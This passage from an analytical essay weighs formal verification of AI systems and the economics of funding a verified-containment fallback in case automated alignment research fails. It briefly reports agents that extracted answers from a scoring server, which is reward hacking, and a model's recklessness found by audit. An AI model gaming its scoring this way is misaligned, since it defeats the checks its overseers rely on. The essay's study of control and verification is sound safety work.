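| DafnyBench | Add hints to a program that has a specification | 68% | 92.7% |
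| Vericoding, Dafny part | Write code and proof for a given specification | 82.2% | – |
| Vericoding, Verus part | The same | 44.3% | – |
| Vericoding, Lean part | The same | 26.8% | – |
| VeriContest, 687 problems | Write specification, code and proof | 5.5% | 7.8% |

The two VeriContest scores come from different systems with different budgets, so the gap between them may not reflect better methods. The fact that both scores are low is more informative than the gap. Scores are much lower when the AI system must also write the specification, though the problems differ in difficulty too.

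Proving a program correct is still harder for AI than writing one. In the *WybeCoder* (2026) experiments, as the system made more attempts, the share of problems for which it wrote a program that passed the tests rose quickly towards 100%, while the share for which it finished a proof rose much more slowly.

All of these benchmarks use fairly small programs, but some systems have gone further. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes one that verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data, and another that produced verified parsers for 20 standard network formats. A firewall would need some of these components, but they are far smaller than seL4, whose proof is 200,000 lines long. We can only guess whether AI could speed up a proof of that size as much as it speeds up a short one.

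### Why a correct proof can still mislead

An AI system would find it very hard to get a false proof past Lean. Tactics can be complicated, and the system may choose them for bad reasons, but they have to produce a proof term, a data structure that records the entire argument from the axioms to the conclusion. A program called the kernel checks this term. If a bug in a tactic or a mistake by the AI system produces an invalid term, the kernel rejects it. To get a false theorem accepted, the system would need a bug in the kernel or an unsound extra axiom. People can look for both, because the kernel is small and Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses.

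Dalrymple argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the kernel's feedback is much harder for a model in training to game than a set of tests, because tests can leave gaps but a proof has to cover every case. The agents that extracted answers from the scoring server in Anthropic's April experiment could not have gotten a false theorem past the kernel this way, because it rejects incomplete proofs.

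The kernel will, however, accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Lahiri gives the example of a program that should return the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification with two conditions:

1. Every element of the result is in both lists.
2. No element appears twice in the result.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The first condition should have required that an element be in the result if *and only if* it is in both lists.

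Lahiri argues that only users can say whether a specification is right, because what they want exists only in their heads. Tests can still help, because a good specification should accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], for example, the correct output is [2, 3]. GPT-4's specification rejects the wrong output [2, 5] but accepts [2], which is also wrong, so only the second test reveals the flaw. Automated checks of this kind found five faulty or mislabelled specifications that human reviewers had missed. But they work only if a person or program generates wrong outputs that expose a flaw, which may be the hard part for the failures that matter most in AI safety.

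Vempaty and colleagues measured how often programs accepted by a verifier come with a useful guarantee. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier team's method for writing verified programs, and the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the results on a set of simple coding problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on the output, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. The earlier method supplied examples of correct outputs, but Dafny assumed these examples were true instead of proving them. Dafny had mostly shown that the programs were well formed and would eventually stop.

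Vempaty and colleagues caution that the 1.9% measures the form of the proofs, since a condition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. Their own system rejects any program without such a reference. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. If the tools and tests are sound, those programs met their specifications but did not do what the task required.

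Errors at this rate would be serious in a larger system. If it had ten parts, each with an independent 11.5% chance of a faulty specification, the chance of at least one fault would be 1 − 0.885¹⁰, or about 71%. Engineers would specify an important system more carefully than an AI system specifies a coding exercise, but coding exercises come with clear descriptions and examples, which someone specifying an electricity grid often would not have.

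A specification can also leave out a requirement that everyone takes for granted, such as speed. In the *AxDafny* experiments, the agent verified 52 of 100 programming problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers translated the verified programs into Python and ran the original tests, 44 of the 52 were too slow, two used too much memory and six passed. Some of the slowness may come from the translation. But a proof that doesn't cover timing would not rule out a controller that causes a blackout by making the right decision too late.

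Even when the formal statement is right, people may misunderstand what the machine has checked. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. This is probably only a nuisance for mathematicians, but if a laboratory's safety case had the same fault, the people approving a release would be reading an argument that the machine had not checked.

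### When proof becomes 20 times faster

Suppose a verified system takes ten years to build and proof accounts for 60% of that time. If AI makes the proof *k* times faster and nothing else changes, the total in years is

T = 4 + 6/k.

A speed-up of 20 cuts the total by nearly six years, to 4.3 years. A company that produces a new model every four months would still produce about 13 models before the system was ready.

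| Speed-up of proof | Total years if nothing else changes | Total years if the other work takes half as long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 8 |
| 2 times | 7 | 5 |
| 5 times | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 20 times | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 times | 4.1 | 2.1 |

Once proof is 20 times faster, speeding it up further saves little time. Going from 20 times to 100 times faster saves about three months, while halving the time for all other work saves two years.

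The figures of 60% and 20 are only illustrative, and in some real cases proof was a smaller share. CompCert took about 14 years from its start to its reported use in nuclear power, and the main proof was finished within the first five. If AI had made all the work of those five years 20 times faster, CompCert would still have taken more than nine years to reach that use.

The same speed-up would cut the estimated lead time for a new verified component from 5–14 years to roughly 3.5–9. The lower figure assumes that proof makes up four fifths of the work on a second kernel, about the same as for seL4. A system that needs a new kind of world model would take about 7–13 years instead of 9–18. Containment built from existing verified parts would still take around 3–5 years because most of the proofs already exist, although AI could speed up the ordinary programming.

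Faster proof may help more with maintenance. Keeping a proof of seL4's size up to date with a new model every four months would have taken a permanent team of about six people. If nearly all of their work was repairing proofs, a twentyfold speed-up would cut it to about 15 weeks of one person's time each year. This would remove one of the main practical objections to verifying software that changes often, as long as the specification stayed the same.

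The evidence for the other stages is thinner. AI might make specification faster. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that shows users example outputs where different versions of a program give different results, and asks which are right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short coding problems, but the method addresses the difficulty that matters by helping people find out what they want. AI also reduces the need to train people to write proofs, though projects will still need people who can read a specification and notice what is missing.

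AI could also speed up work on the theory that guaranteed safe AI needs, since AI systems are now solving research problems in mathematics, but nobody has measured this effect. World models also depend on data about the world, such as how often power stations break down, which an AI system can't get from mathematical proof.

Getting a proof accepted is the part of verification that AI has changed least. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind much of modern physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Regulators deciding whether to trust an AI system with a power grid would probably be at least as cautious.

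### How ARIA changed its plan

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has already had to decide what to fund when AI might soon do some of the work for free. It began in 2024 with three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning to develop AI systems that could use them, and applications. Ammann writes that the original plan was to show frontier AI doing valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

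In April 2025, nine research teams received funding to work on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one team, which aimed to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries across Britain's grid. The team planned to write safety specifications and test problems for AI agents that would manage these devices. Grid operators had avoided such agents because nobody could guarantee that they were safe.

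In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. It had set aside £18 million for the phase, nearly a third of the programme's budget, but had not yet awarded it. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, told colleagues that they would more likely than not have chosen no team. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would "come online soon by default". The decision came after ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop.

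The results since then mostly support Dalrymple's judgement about proof. General-purpose models now write Lean proofs of research mathematics and most of the hints in DafnyBench, without funding from ARIA's £18 million. There is much less evidence that these models can write sound world models or complete specifications, and the programme needs both. The decision still looks reasonable, because ARIA moved the money to tools, some of which are meant to help people write and check specifications.

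ARIA then also changed the applications, dropping a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids. Existing projects would be completed, and a few might be extended. The programme had hoped to show that guaranteed systems were a much safer way to offer powerful AI than open access to a chatbot. According to the programme, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that developers might keep high-risk AI from the public. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

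In her thesis of May 2026, she says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control, which now send data over the open internet. He chose information technology partly because results come faster there. ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, previously led DARPA's HACMS programme.

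The tools ARIA is paying for are more ambitious than the first applications. Existing proof software was built for people, and Ammann wants a system that lets many AI agents work on the same large model at once. It would accept a new theorem only with a valid proof, so no agent could add a false result for the others to build on.

The programme also aims to extend AI-written proofs from software to physical systems, with certificates that are hard to find but much easier to check. One example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system. If the number always falls until the system reaches a safe resting point, the system must settle there. An AI can search for a suitable function, and a small checker can confirm that it works. Such a certificate still depends on a good world model.

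Ammann expects the most important applications to come after the programme ends in 2027, from other people using its open-source tools. One of her open questions is whether it is safe to assume frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### Who is building a fallback for general AI

ARIA now mainly funds tools and secure software. A laboratory could use both to contain a powerful model, but neither would achieve the programme's original goal of a gatekeeper for highly capable general AI.

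Most other public funding for AI safety and security in Britain is going to work other than formal verification. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has £27 million for about 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. ARIA is one of its backers, but the money is for alignment research in general. In October 2026 the government announced about £600 million more for AI security and related work. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* lists £120 million for the Institute and £130 million for cyber defence, but no item specifically for formal verification. Some of the cyber defence money could still pay for verified software.

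AI companies are making their models better at writing proofs for their own reasons, and with far larger budgets than ARIA's. Dalrymple expects them to train new models on ARIA's tools and examples, which would make those models better at using the tools. The companies have less reason to pay for detailed world models of power grids or economies, or for the slow work of getting people to agree on a safety specification.

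Yoshua Bengio, one of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 proposal, launched the non-profit LawZero in 2025. It is developing what may be the closest thing to the original gatekeeper, an AI system that would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, so that a separate safeguard could block dangerous actions. This could cover many situations that nobody knows how to model formally. But the estimates would come from a trained neural network, so a laboratory would still have to test how far it could trust them.

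## The value of funding the tools before they are needed

AI may soon write proofs at a small fraction of their present cost, which gives funders a good reason to wait a few years. But if they wait too long, they may be unable to get verified tools by the time a laboratory needs them, however much they spend. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, first for forests and later for factories.

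### Keeping a choice open

Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known, compared with acting on present knowledge. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea for land that an owner can either develop or leave wild. The owner can develop a forest later but cannot restore an old forest after replacing it with a car park. If the owner will soon know more about the benefits, waiting can be the better choice even when development looks slightly better today. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar problem, whether to build a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

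Anthony Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets the idea out for two periods. Let B(a, θ) be the later benefit of choice a when the facts turn out to be θ. For an owner who has kept both choices open, the option value is

E[max B(a, θ)] − max E[B(a, θ)],

where E is the average over everything θ might be, and max picks the best choice a. In the first term the owner learns the facts and then chooses, while in the second the owner chooses on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because an owner who knows the facts can still make the choice they would have made in ignorance, and will change it only for something better.

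*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) applies similar reasoning to companies that can invest now or later. Fisher shows that the two kinds of option value are formally the same, and that waiting has value only because the investor learns from it. According to the OECD, option value likewise arises only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and a chance to learn more.

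A funder considering guaranteed safe AI faces all three, with one important difference. The owner of a forest keeps both choices open by doing nothing, but a funder who does nothing keeps the money free for other uses and loses time that cannot be recovered. Early funding keeps the fallback available, meaning the verified tools a laboratory would turn to if automated alignment failed.

### A model with five years to run

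The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a laboratory will learn in year 2 whether automated alignment research has failed, and there is a 30% chance that it has. If it has failed, the laboratory needs the fallback by year 5. Building the fallback takes four years from scratch, but only 2.5 years after the decision to go ahead if a small programme has been running since year 0. The fallback has a 30% chance of working, and if it works it is worth 100 in whatever unit the funder prefers. A full shift of people and money costs 10 in the same unit. If automated alignment succeeds, the fallback adds nothing.

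A funder who makes a full shift now has the fallback by year 4, but pays for it whether or not anyone needs it. The expected value is

0.3 × 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 9 − 10 = −1.

A funder who waits without a programme would start in year 2 and finish in year 6, a year too late. The funder would therefore not spend the 10, and waiting would be worth nothing. To finish in time, a funder without a programme would have to start by year 1, a year before the news arrives.

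With the small programme, the funder can wait for the news, make the full shift only if it is bad, and finish in year 4.5. Before the cost of the programme itself, this is worth

0.3 × (0.3 × 100 − 10) = 0.3 × 20 = 6.

The 6 is an option value in Fisher's sense. If a funder with the programme in place had to decide before the news, its best choice would be to abandon the fallback, for a value of 0. Being able to decide after the news raises that value to 6. Without the programme, the news is worth nothing, because it comes too late for the funder to act on it.

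The programme is therefore worth funding at any cost below 6. If it costs 1, a tenth of the cost of a full shift, the funder gains 5 on average. But 91% of the time the programme will look like a waste of money afterwards, because in 70% of cases nobody needs the fallback and in another 21% it doesn't work.

The figure of −1 somewhat understates the value of the full shift, because it assumes that the funder spends all 10 whatever happens. Suppose the funder starts a full shift in year 1, spends the money evenly over four years, and stops if the news is good. The funder has spent only 2.5 by year 2, so the expected cost is 2.5 + 0.3 × 7.5 = 4.75, and the policy is worth 4.25. That is close to the 5 from the small programme, and better than a programme costing 2. But the policy only works if the funder can stop, and researchers who have changed jobs and dropped their old projects can't easily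 go back.

The results also depend heavily on how likely the fallback is to work once automated alignment has failed. A probability of 30% is about right if undetected errors by AI agents would ruin both approaches, as in the earlier example, where proof worked in 29% of the cases where testing failed. If the two approaches failed independently and the fallback worked 70% of the time, the small programme would be worth 18 before its cost, and even an immediate full shift would be worth 11. Below 10%, the full shift would not be worth making even after bad news, and the small programme would be worthless.

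### When the early programme adds nothing

In the model, the funder has three years to finish the fallback after bad news arrives. Finishing it takes 2.5 years with the programme and four without, so the fallback is ready in time only if the programme was funded. If the funder had only two years, the fallback would be late either way. If the funder had five, it would be ready in time even without the programme.

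A funder who thought bad news was equally likely to leave anywhere from zero to six years would see a 25% chance of its leaving between 2.5 and four years. The programme would then add only 1.5, not much more than its cost of 1.

AI could also remove the advantage of starting early. If AI cuts the cold start from four years to two, a funder who waits for the news can still finish in year 4. Waiting is then worth 6 without any programme, and the early programme adds nothing. If q is the chance that AI will do this in time, the early programme adds an expected 6(1 − q). A programme that costs 1 is therefore worth funding if q is below about 83%.

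Whether AI can do this depends on how much of the four years is spent on proof. If proof takes 60% of the time, making it six times faster cuts the total to two years. If it takes only 20%, even instant proofs leave 3.2 years of other work, and a cold start in year 2 still finishes too late. Most of the delay with the CompCert compiler came after the main proof, which suggests that the second case is common for tools that cautious customers have to accept.

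A five-year deadline also rules out some fallbacks. Containment built from existing verified parts takes about three to five years, so it fits the model fairly well. A system that needs a new kind of world model would take around seven to 13 years, even if proof were twenty times faster. Neither a small programme nor a full shift would have it ready by year 5, so funding it can be justified only if the deadline is later.

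### The case for waiting

Postponing even a profitable project can earn more on average if its cost may fall without any effort by the investor. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives the example of a project that costs 3 today and returns 3.2 for certain. Next year the cost will be either 2 or 4, with equal probability, whether or not anyone has started. Starting today earns 0.2. Waiting a year and going ahead only if the cost falls earns 1.2 half the time, or 0.6 on average.

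The cost of proof will probably keep falling, which makes waiting even more attractive. The work specific to seL4 took about 11 person-years, or £1.65 million at an assumed £150,000 per person-year. If AI makes such work twenty times faster within two years, the same proof will need about £80,000 of staff time, plus computing. ARIA acted on a similar expectation when it cancelled £18 million of machine-learning funding.

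Later work can also be better directed, because it is hard to tell far in advance which work will be useful. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord calls this problem "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that another risk mattered more, that policy would have achieved more than research, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. For these reasons, he thinks specific research done now could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. A specification written for today's AI agents could easily lose most of its value in this way if laboratories use a very different kind of agent in five years.

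However, Ord was thinking about much longer delays. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he put most of the risk 25 to 35 years away. People can see what they will need in five years much more clearly than what they will need in 30, so the discount for a fallback should be far smaller. He advised spending the decade to 2024 mainly on setting direction, improving skills and attracting people, and leaving more of the research on specific risks until later.

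### The case for starting

Some costs stay unknown until somebody does the work. In another of Pindyck's examples, the first phase of a project costs 1, and there is an even chance that the project will then need a second phase costing 4. The finished project is worth 2.8. The average cost is 3, so the project seems to lose 0.2. But the investor can stop if the second phase proves necessary. Paying 1 for an even chance of 2.8 gives an average gain of 0.4, so it makes sense to begin.

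Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever the owner does. News about automated alignment mostly fits that assumption, because it will come out of the laboratories whether or not anyone funds a fallback. But we will learn whether people can write an adequate safety specification for an AI research agent only if someone tries to write one.

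The small programme may therefore have value beyond the years it saves. Suppose that by year 2 it also shows whether the fallback would work. The funder then makes the full shift only if automated alignment has failed and the fallback works. This plan is worth 0.3 × 0.3 × 90 = 8.1. The extra 2.1 comes from not spending 10 on a fallback that was going to fail. The results of real programmes are less certain, so 2.1 is an upper limit.

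The table compares the three policies under each of these assumptions. The small programme costs 1, which the last column has already deducted.

| Assumption | Full shift now | Wait, then decide | Small programme, then decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original figures | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| The fallback works 70% of the time | 11 | 0 | 17 |
| The news arrives in year 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| AI cuts the cold start to two years | −1 | 6 | 5 |
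| The programme shows whether the fallback will work | −1 | 0 | 7.1 |
| AI cuts the cold start, and the programme shows whether the fallback will work | −1 | 6 | 7.1 |

The last row matters most to a funder who expects AI to do most of the building. In that case, the programme no longer saves useful time, but the knowledge it produces can still be worth more than the programme costs.

It is also better to build up people and organisations early. Ord argues that the sooner work changes a field's direction, improves its skills or brings in new people, the longer the field benefits. He thinks an hour spent early on attracting people could well produce a hundred hours of later work. A commenter on his essay adds that interesting research attracts people more readily than talk about doing research, so even this kind of growth needs some real projects.

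Money can't always make up for a late start, because new specialists have to be trained by existing ones. If each specialist can train one newcomer every two years, a field of 10 people grows to 20 after two years and 40 after four. A funder who needs 40 specialists in year 4 therefore has to start now. If the funder waits until year 2, there will still be only 10 people to teach, and the field will reach only 20 by year 4.

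Ord also mentions "serial depth", meaning that some work can't start until other work is done. He was least certain of this consideration because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most. Verified systems give stronger evidence for it. About 17 years passed between CompCert's main proof and its first certification credit in aircraft software. An AI company could move much faster than an aviation regulator, but its staff would still need to test a tool in ordinary use before relying on it in an emergency.

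Long construction times can weaken the usual case for waiting when demand is uncertain. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electricity company that must order new capacity before it knows what demand will be. When construction takes one year, greater uncertainty leads the company to invest later and build larger plants. When it takes eight years, uncertainty matters much less, and for plausible figures it makes the company invest slightly earlier and build smaller plants. The longer construction takes, the longer a shortage can last if the company waits to see demand before ordering.

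A small, early investment is close to the best choice in the model of the fallback. The comparison is limited because the electricity company expects demand to grow, whereas a laboratory may never need its fallback. Long construction times don't always favour more investment. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* finds that, when the delay is long enough, investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls.

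Drug companies also spend heavily on projects that may never reach a market. *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies* (McGrath and Nerkar, 2004) found, in a large sample of patents, that these companies' research spending is consistent with buying options. The finding doesn't show that the options were good value.

### Preparing for an early deadline

Nobody knows when, or whether, a laboratory will need a fallback. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that this uncertainty favours preparing for early deadlines, even if they are less likely than late ones. Many other people will have time to work on the problem if the deadline is late, but only the people working now can help if it is early.

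His argument relies on diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the work adds roughly the same chance of solving it, so the value of one more person-year is proportional to 1/r, where r is the total work people will do before the deadline. If people would do 200 person-years of work on a fallback before an early deadline and 2,000 before a late one, an extra person-year is ten times as useful if the deadline is early. The funder should therefore prepare for the early deadline unless that deadline is less than a tenth as likely as the late one.

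Cotton-Barratt applied this to AI arriving soon (S), within 20 years of 2015, or later (L), in the 50 years after that. Let p be the probability of each case and n the relevance of work done now. The value of extra work on the early case, compared with the late one, is

(p(S)/p(L)) × (n(S)/n(L)) × (r(L)/r(S)).

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, and the product of the medians is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable, although they thought that case much less likely.

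His other model assumes that work attracts more work. Someone who increases the total effort on a problem by 1% today makes that total 1% larger permanently, so a late deadline gives the extra effort time to grow. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimates give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the late case about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between the two models.

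Neither number is reliable. The researchers disagreed so much that their most extreme estimates would put the first result anywhere from 0.12 to 153. The probabilities are also from 2015. Someone who now thinks the early and late cases are equally likely, and keeps the other medians, would get 15 from the first model and 3 from the second, so both would favour the early case.

In the discussion of Ord's essay, one commenter objected to a similar argument on the grounds that whoever does the easy work first leaves harder work for everyone else, so the gain from going early should cancel out. This is a good objection if the deadline is late and others will do the same work anyway, but it fails if the deadline is early, because the others won't have time to do that work.

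A funder can prepare for more than one deadline. Cotton-Barratt suggests separate efforts for early and late deadlines, and Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* argues that deep uncertainty about AI timelines matters especially for planning a portfolio of work. For guaranteed safe AI, that could mean funding containment that might be ready within five years and, separately, the theory of world models, which would help only if the deadline is much later.

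### Researchers taken from testing

The programme's cost of 1 covers only money. The programme also needs researchers, some of whom would otherwise be improving audits or checking the work of automated researchers. If they leave that work, automated alignment is more likely to fail.

The model can put a price on this. Suppose success in automated alignment is worth 100, the same as a working fallback after a failure. With no programme and a 30% chance of failure, the expected value is 70. With the programme, a failure still leaves an average of 20, so if p is the chance of failure, the expected value is

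100(1 − p) + 20p − 1 = 99 − 80p.

At a 30% chance of failure this comes to 75, and it drops to 70 when the chance reaches about 36%. The programme is therefore worth having only if losing researchers adds less than about six percentage points to the chance of failure.

Ten of the roughly 600 people who worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk in 2025 would probably not have that large an effect, but much depends on which ten. For example, once Anthropic's researchers had thought of the right test, their existing auditing system easily reproduced the recklessness of Claude Mythos 5. A few people who thought of such a test before a release could do more good than if they worked on a verified component that is years away.

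A programme can avoid much of this loss by hiring from outside the field. Engineers who verify chips, compilers or cryptographic software seldom work on alignment audits, so hiring them takes little effort away from testing. This is harder for specifications, because the people who can say what a safe AI research agent must never do are often the same people who can design a good audit of one. Their work on the fallback is also the work that AI is least likely to replace.

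### What to buy first if AI does the rest

If AI can write proofs cheaply in year 2, proofs written by hand and courses that teach only proof writing lose most of their value. Specialised AI systems for proving things do too, unless they do something that general-purpose models can't.

Records of how the world behaves remain useful over time. The proof about standby power, for example, depended on a figure for how widely electricity shortfalls vary. Collecting five winters of data on power station breakdowns takes about five years. A funder who might want a verified grid controller later should therefore pay for the records now, which may cost little if the operator already keeps most of them.

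Agreeing on evidence also takes time, and AI may not shorten it much. A laboratory and its regulator could decide in advance which properties a containment system must have, who will check the specification, and what tests the system must pass in ordinary use. They may need to change the details later, but they would have found their disagreements before they were in a hurry.

Verified containment is also useful when automated alignment succeeds, because it protects a laboratory from ordinary attackers as well. If containment were worth 2 in every case, a programme costing 1 would be worth funding even if AI removed the whole advantage of starting early. The funder should still begin with the design, the specification and existing verified parts, and leave new proofs until last.

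The cheapest useful project to fund may be a test of whether the fallback can work. One team could write a specification for containing a single AI research agent, and a second team could look for harm that the specification allows. The first team would fix each gap, and a new team would then look for more. If the new teams still found serious gaps easily after several rounds, the funder would have good reason not to spend 10 on a full shift, however quickly AI could write the proofs.

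## Setting the conditions for a shift in advance

A funder with a small programme in place can wait for news about automated alignment and pay for the full shift only if the news is bad. In the running example, the news arrives in year 2 and everyone can tell whether it is good or bad. Real news is likely to be harder to interpret, such as a poor audit score or a disputed paper, and people who have spent years on a method can nearly always find a reason to give it another six months. A funder can guard against this by choosing a trigger, an observation named in advance that commits an organisation to a stated change of course.

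### What makes a good trigger

A promise to "reconsider our approach if alignment research stops making progress" would be a poor trigger, because it leaves open how to measure progress, who will measure it and what reconsidering involves. A better one would be a promise to move 50 researchers to verified containment within three months if auditors miss six or more of 20 newly planted flaws in each of two successive generations of models. Anyone with the results could check whether the condition had been met, and the organisation could not claim to have kept its promise while doing nothing.

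Anthropic has set at least one goal that is nearly this precise. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it aimed to build an internal system by January 2027 that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic compared the two using bounties that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. But it judged the result itself, and its roadmap goals are not hard commitments, so if it had missed the target, it would only have had to report the failure.

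A trigger that includes a number can still leave room for argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. One way to cross it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In August the company did not believe its models had reached this threshold, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express.

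The estimate is just below 2, but the interval extends well above it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought after reading the findings and the policy that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been passed. Much of this disagreement would disappear if the policy stated how probable a doubling has to be before it counts.

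A trigger also has to come early enough. If the signal arrives at time t, the remaining lead time is L and the laboratory needs the fallback by time D, then the trigger is useful only if

t + L ≤ D.

In the running example, D is year 5. With the small programme, L is 2.5 years, so the signal must arrive by year 2.5. Verified containment built from existing parts takes about three to five years, so if a laboratory expected to need it by the end of 2031, the latest date for its signal would fall between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

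This rules out the most convincing evidence, a catastrophe caused by a model that had passed every test, which would settle the question but come too late to help. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that if the next model will itself do alignment research, its safety assessment must also include an estimate of whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the model after it. A fall in that estimate could give the laboratory an earlier signal, one model generation in advance.

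### How likely failure has to be

Let p be the probability that automated alignment has failed, w the chance that the fallback works if it has, V the value of a working fallback and C the cost of a full shift. The shift gains pwV on average and costs C, so it is worth making when

p > C / (wV).

In the running model, the threshold is 10 / (0.3 × 100), or one third. The funder started just below it, at 30%, so an immediate full shift lost 1. The table shows how the threshold changes with the cost of the shift and the fallback's chance of working, with V fixed at 100.

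| Cost of a full shift | Fallback works 10% of the time | Fallback works 30% of the time | Fallback works 70% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 50% | 17% | 7% |
| 10 | 100% | 33% | 14% |
| 20 | Never worth making | 67% | 29% |

At a threshold of one third, a funder can be right to shift while still thinking that automated alignment will probably succeed. But the cost C must include everything the organisation gives up. If the shift takes good auditors away from their work, C may be much higher than the budgeted amount.

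People who agree on the threshold can still disagree about whether a signal is enough to cross it, because they start with different probabilities of failure. Someone who starts at 30% needs evidence about 1.2 times as likely under failure as under success, while someone who starts at 5% needs evidence 9.5 times as likely. Once the signal arrives, each will be tempted to adjust their starting probability to fit the conclusion they prefer, so they should settle this difference when they choose the trigger.

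### A signal that misses failures

So far we have assumed that news about whether automated alignment is working is perfectly reliable. In a hidden stall, no news of the failure arrives, because the research looks successful to the people doing it. Suppose instead that the trigger for shifting effort fires in 60% of the cases where automated alignment has failed, and gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where it is working.

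Out of 1,000 such cases, 300 are failures. The trigger catches 180 of them and misses 120. It also fires in 70 of the 700 successes. After an alarm, the probability of failure is 180/250, or 72%, so the funder makes the shift. Without an alarm it is 120/750, or 16%, which is below one third, so the funder does not. A shift gains 20 on average if alignment has failed and wastes 10 if it hasn't. Waiting for the signal is therefore worth

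0.18 × 20 − 0.07 × 10 = 2.9,

compared with 6 when the signal was perfect. Missed failures account for 2.4 of the loss and false alarms for 0.7.

The small programme costs 1, so its net gain is still 1.9, while a full shift now loses 1. On these figures, an unreliable signal does not justify an immediate shift, but it makes waiting much less attractive. Shifting at once beats waiting if the funder already puts the chance of failure above about 47%, compared with 90% if the signal were perfect.

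The choice changes if the fallback works 70% of the time. With a perfect signal, the small programme was worth 17 after its cost, compared with 11 for an immediate full shift. With the imperfect signal, it is worth only 9.1, so the funder should shift now. Even if the trigger were not met, the chance of failure would be 16%, above the 14% threshold, so the funder would want to shift anyway.

The unreliable signal also reduces the most a funder should pay for the programme, from 6 to 2.9. If there is more than about a 66% chance that AI will remove the advantage of an early start, the time saved no longer justifies a programme costing 1. The programme would then be worth funding only if the funder could learn enough from it about whether the fallback can work.

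An organisation can adjust how easily a trigger fires, but catching more failures usually means accepting more false alarms. The table uses invented figures for four settings, all with the original 30% chance of failure and a fallback that works 30% of the time.

| Setting | Failures caught | False alarms | Value of waiting for the signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 40% | 2% | 2.3 |
| As in the example | 60% | 10% | 2.9 |
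| Loose | 80% | 25% | 3.1 |
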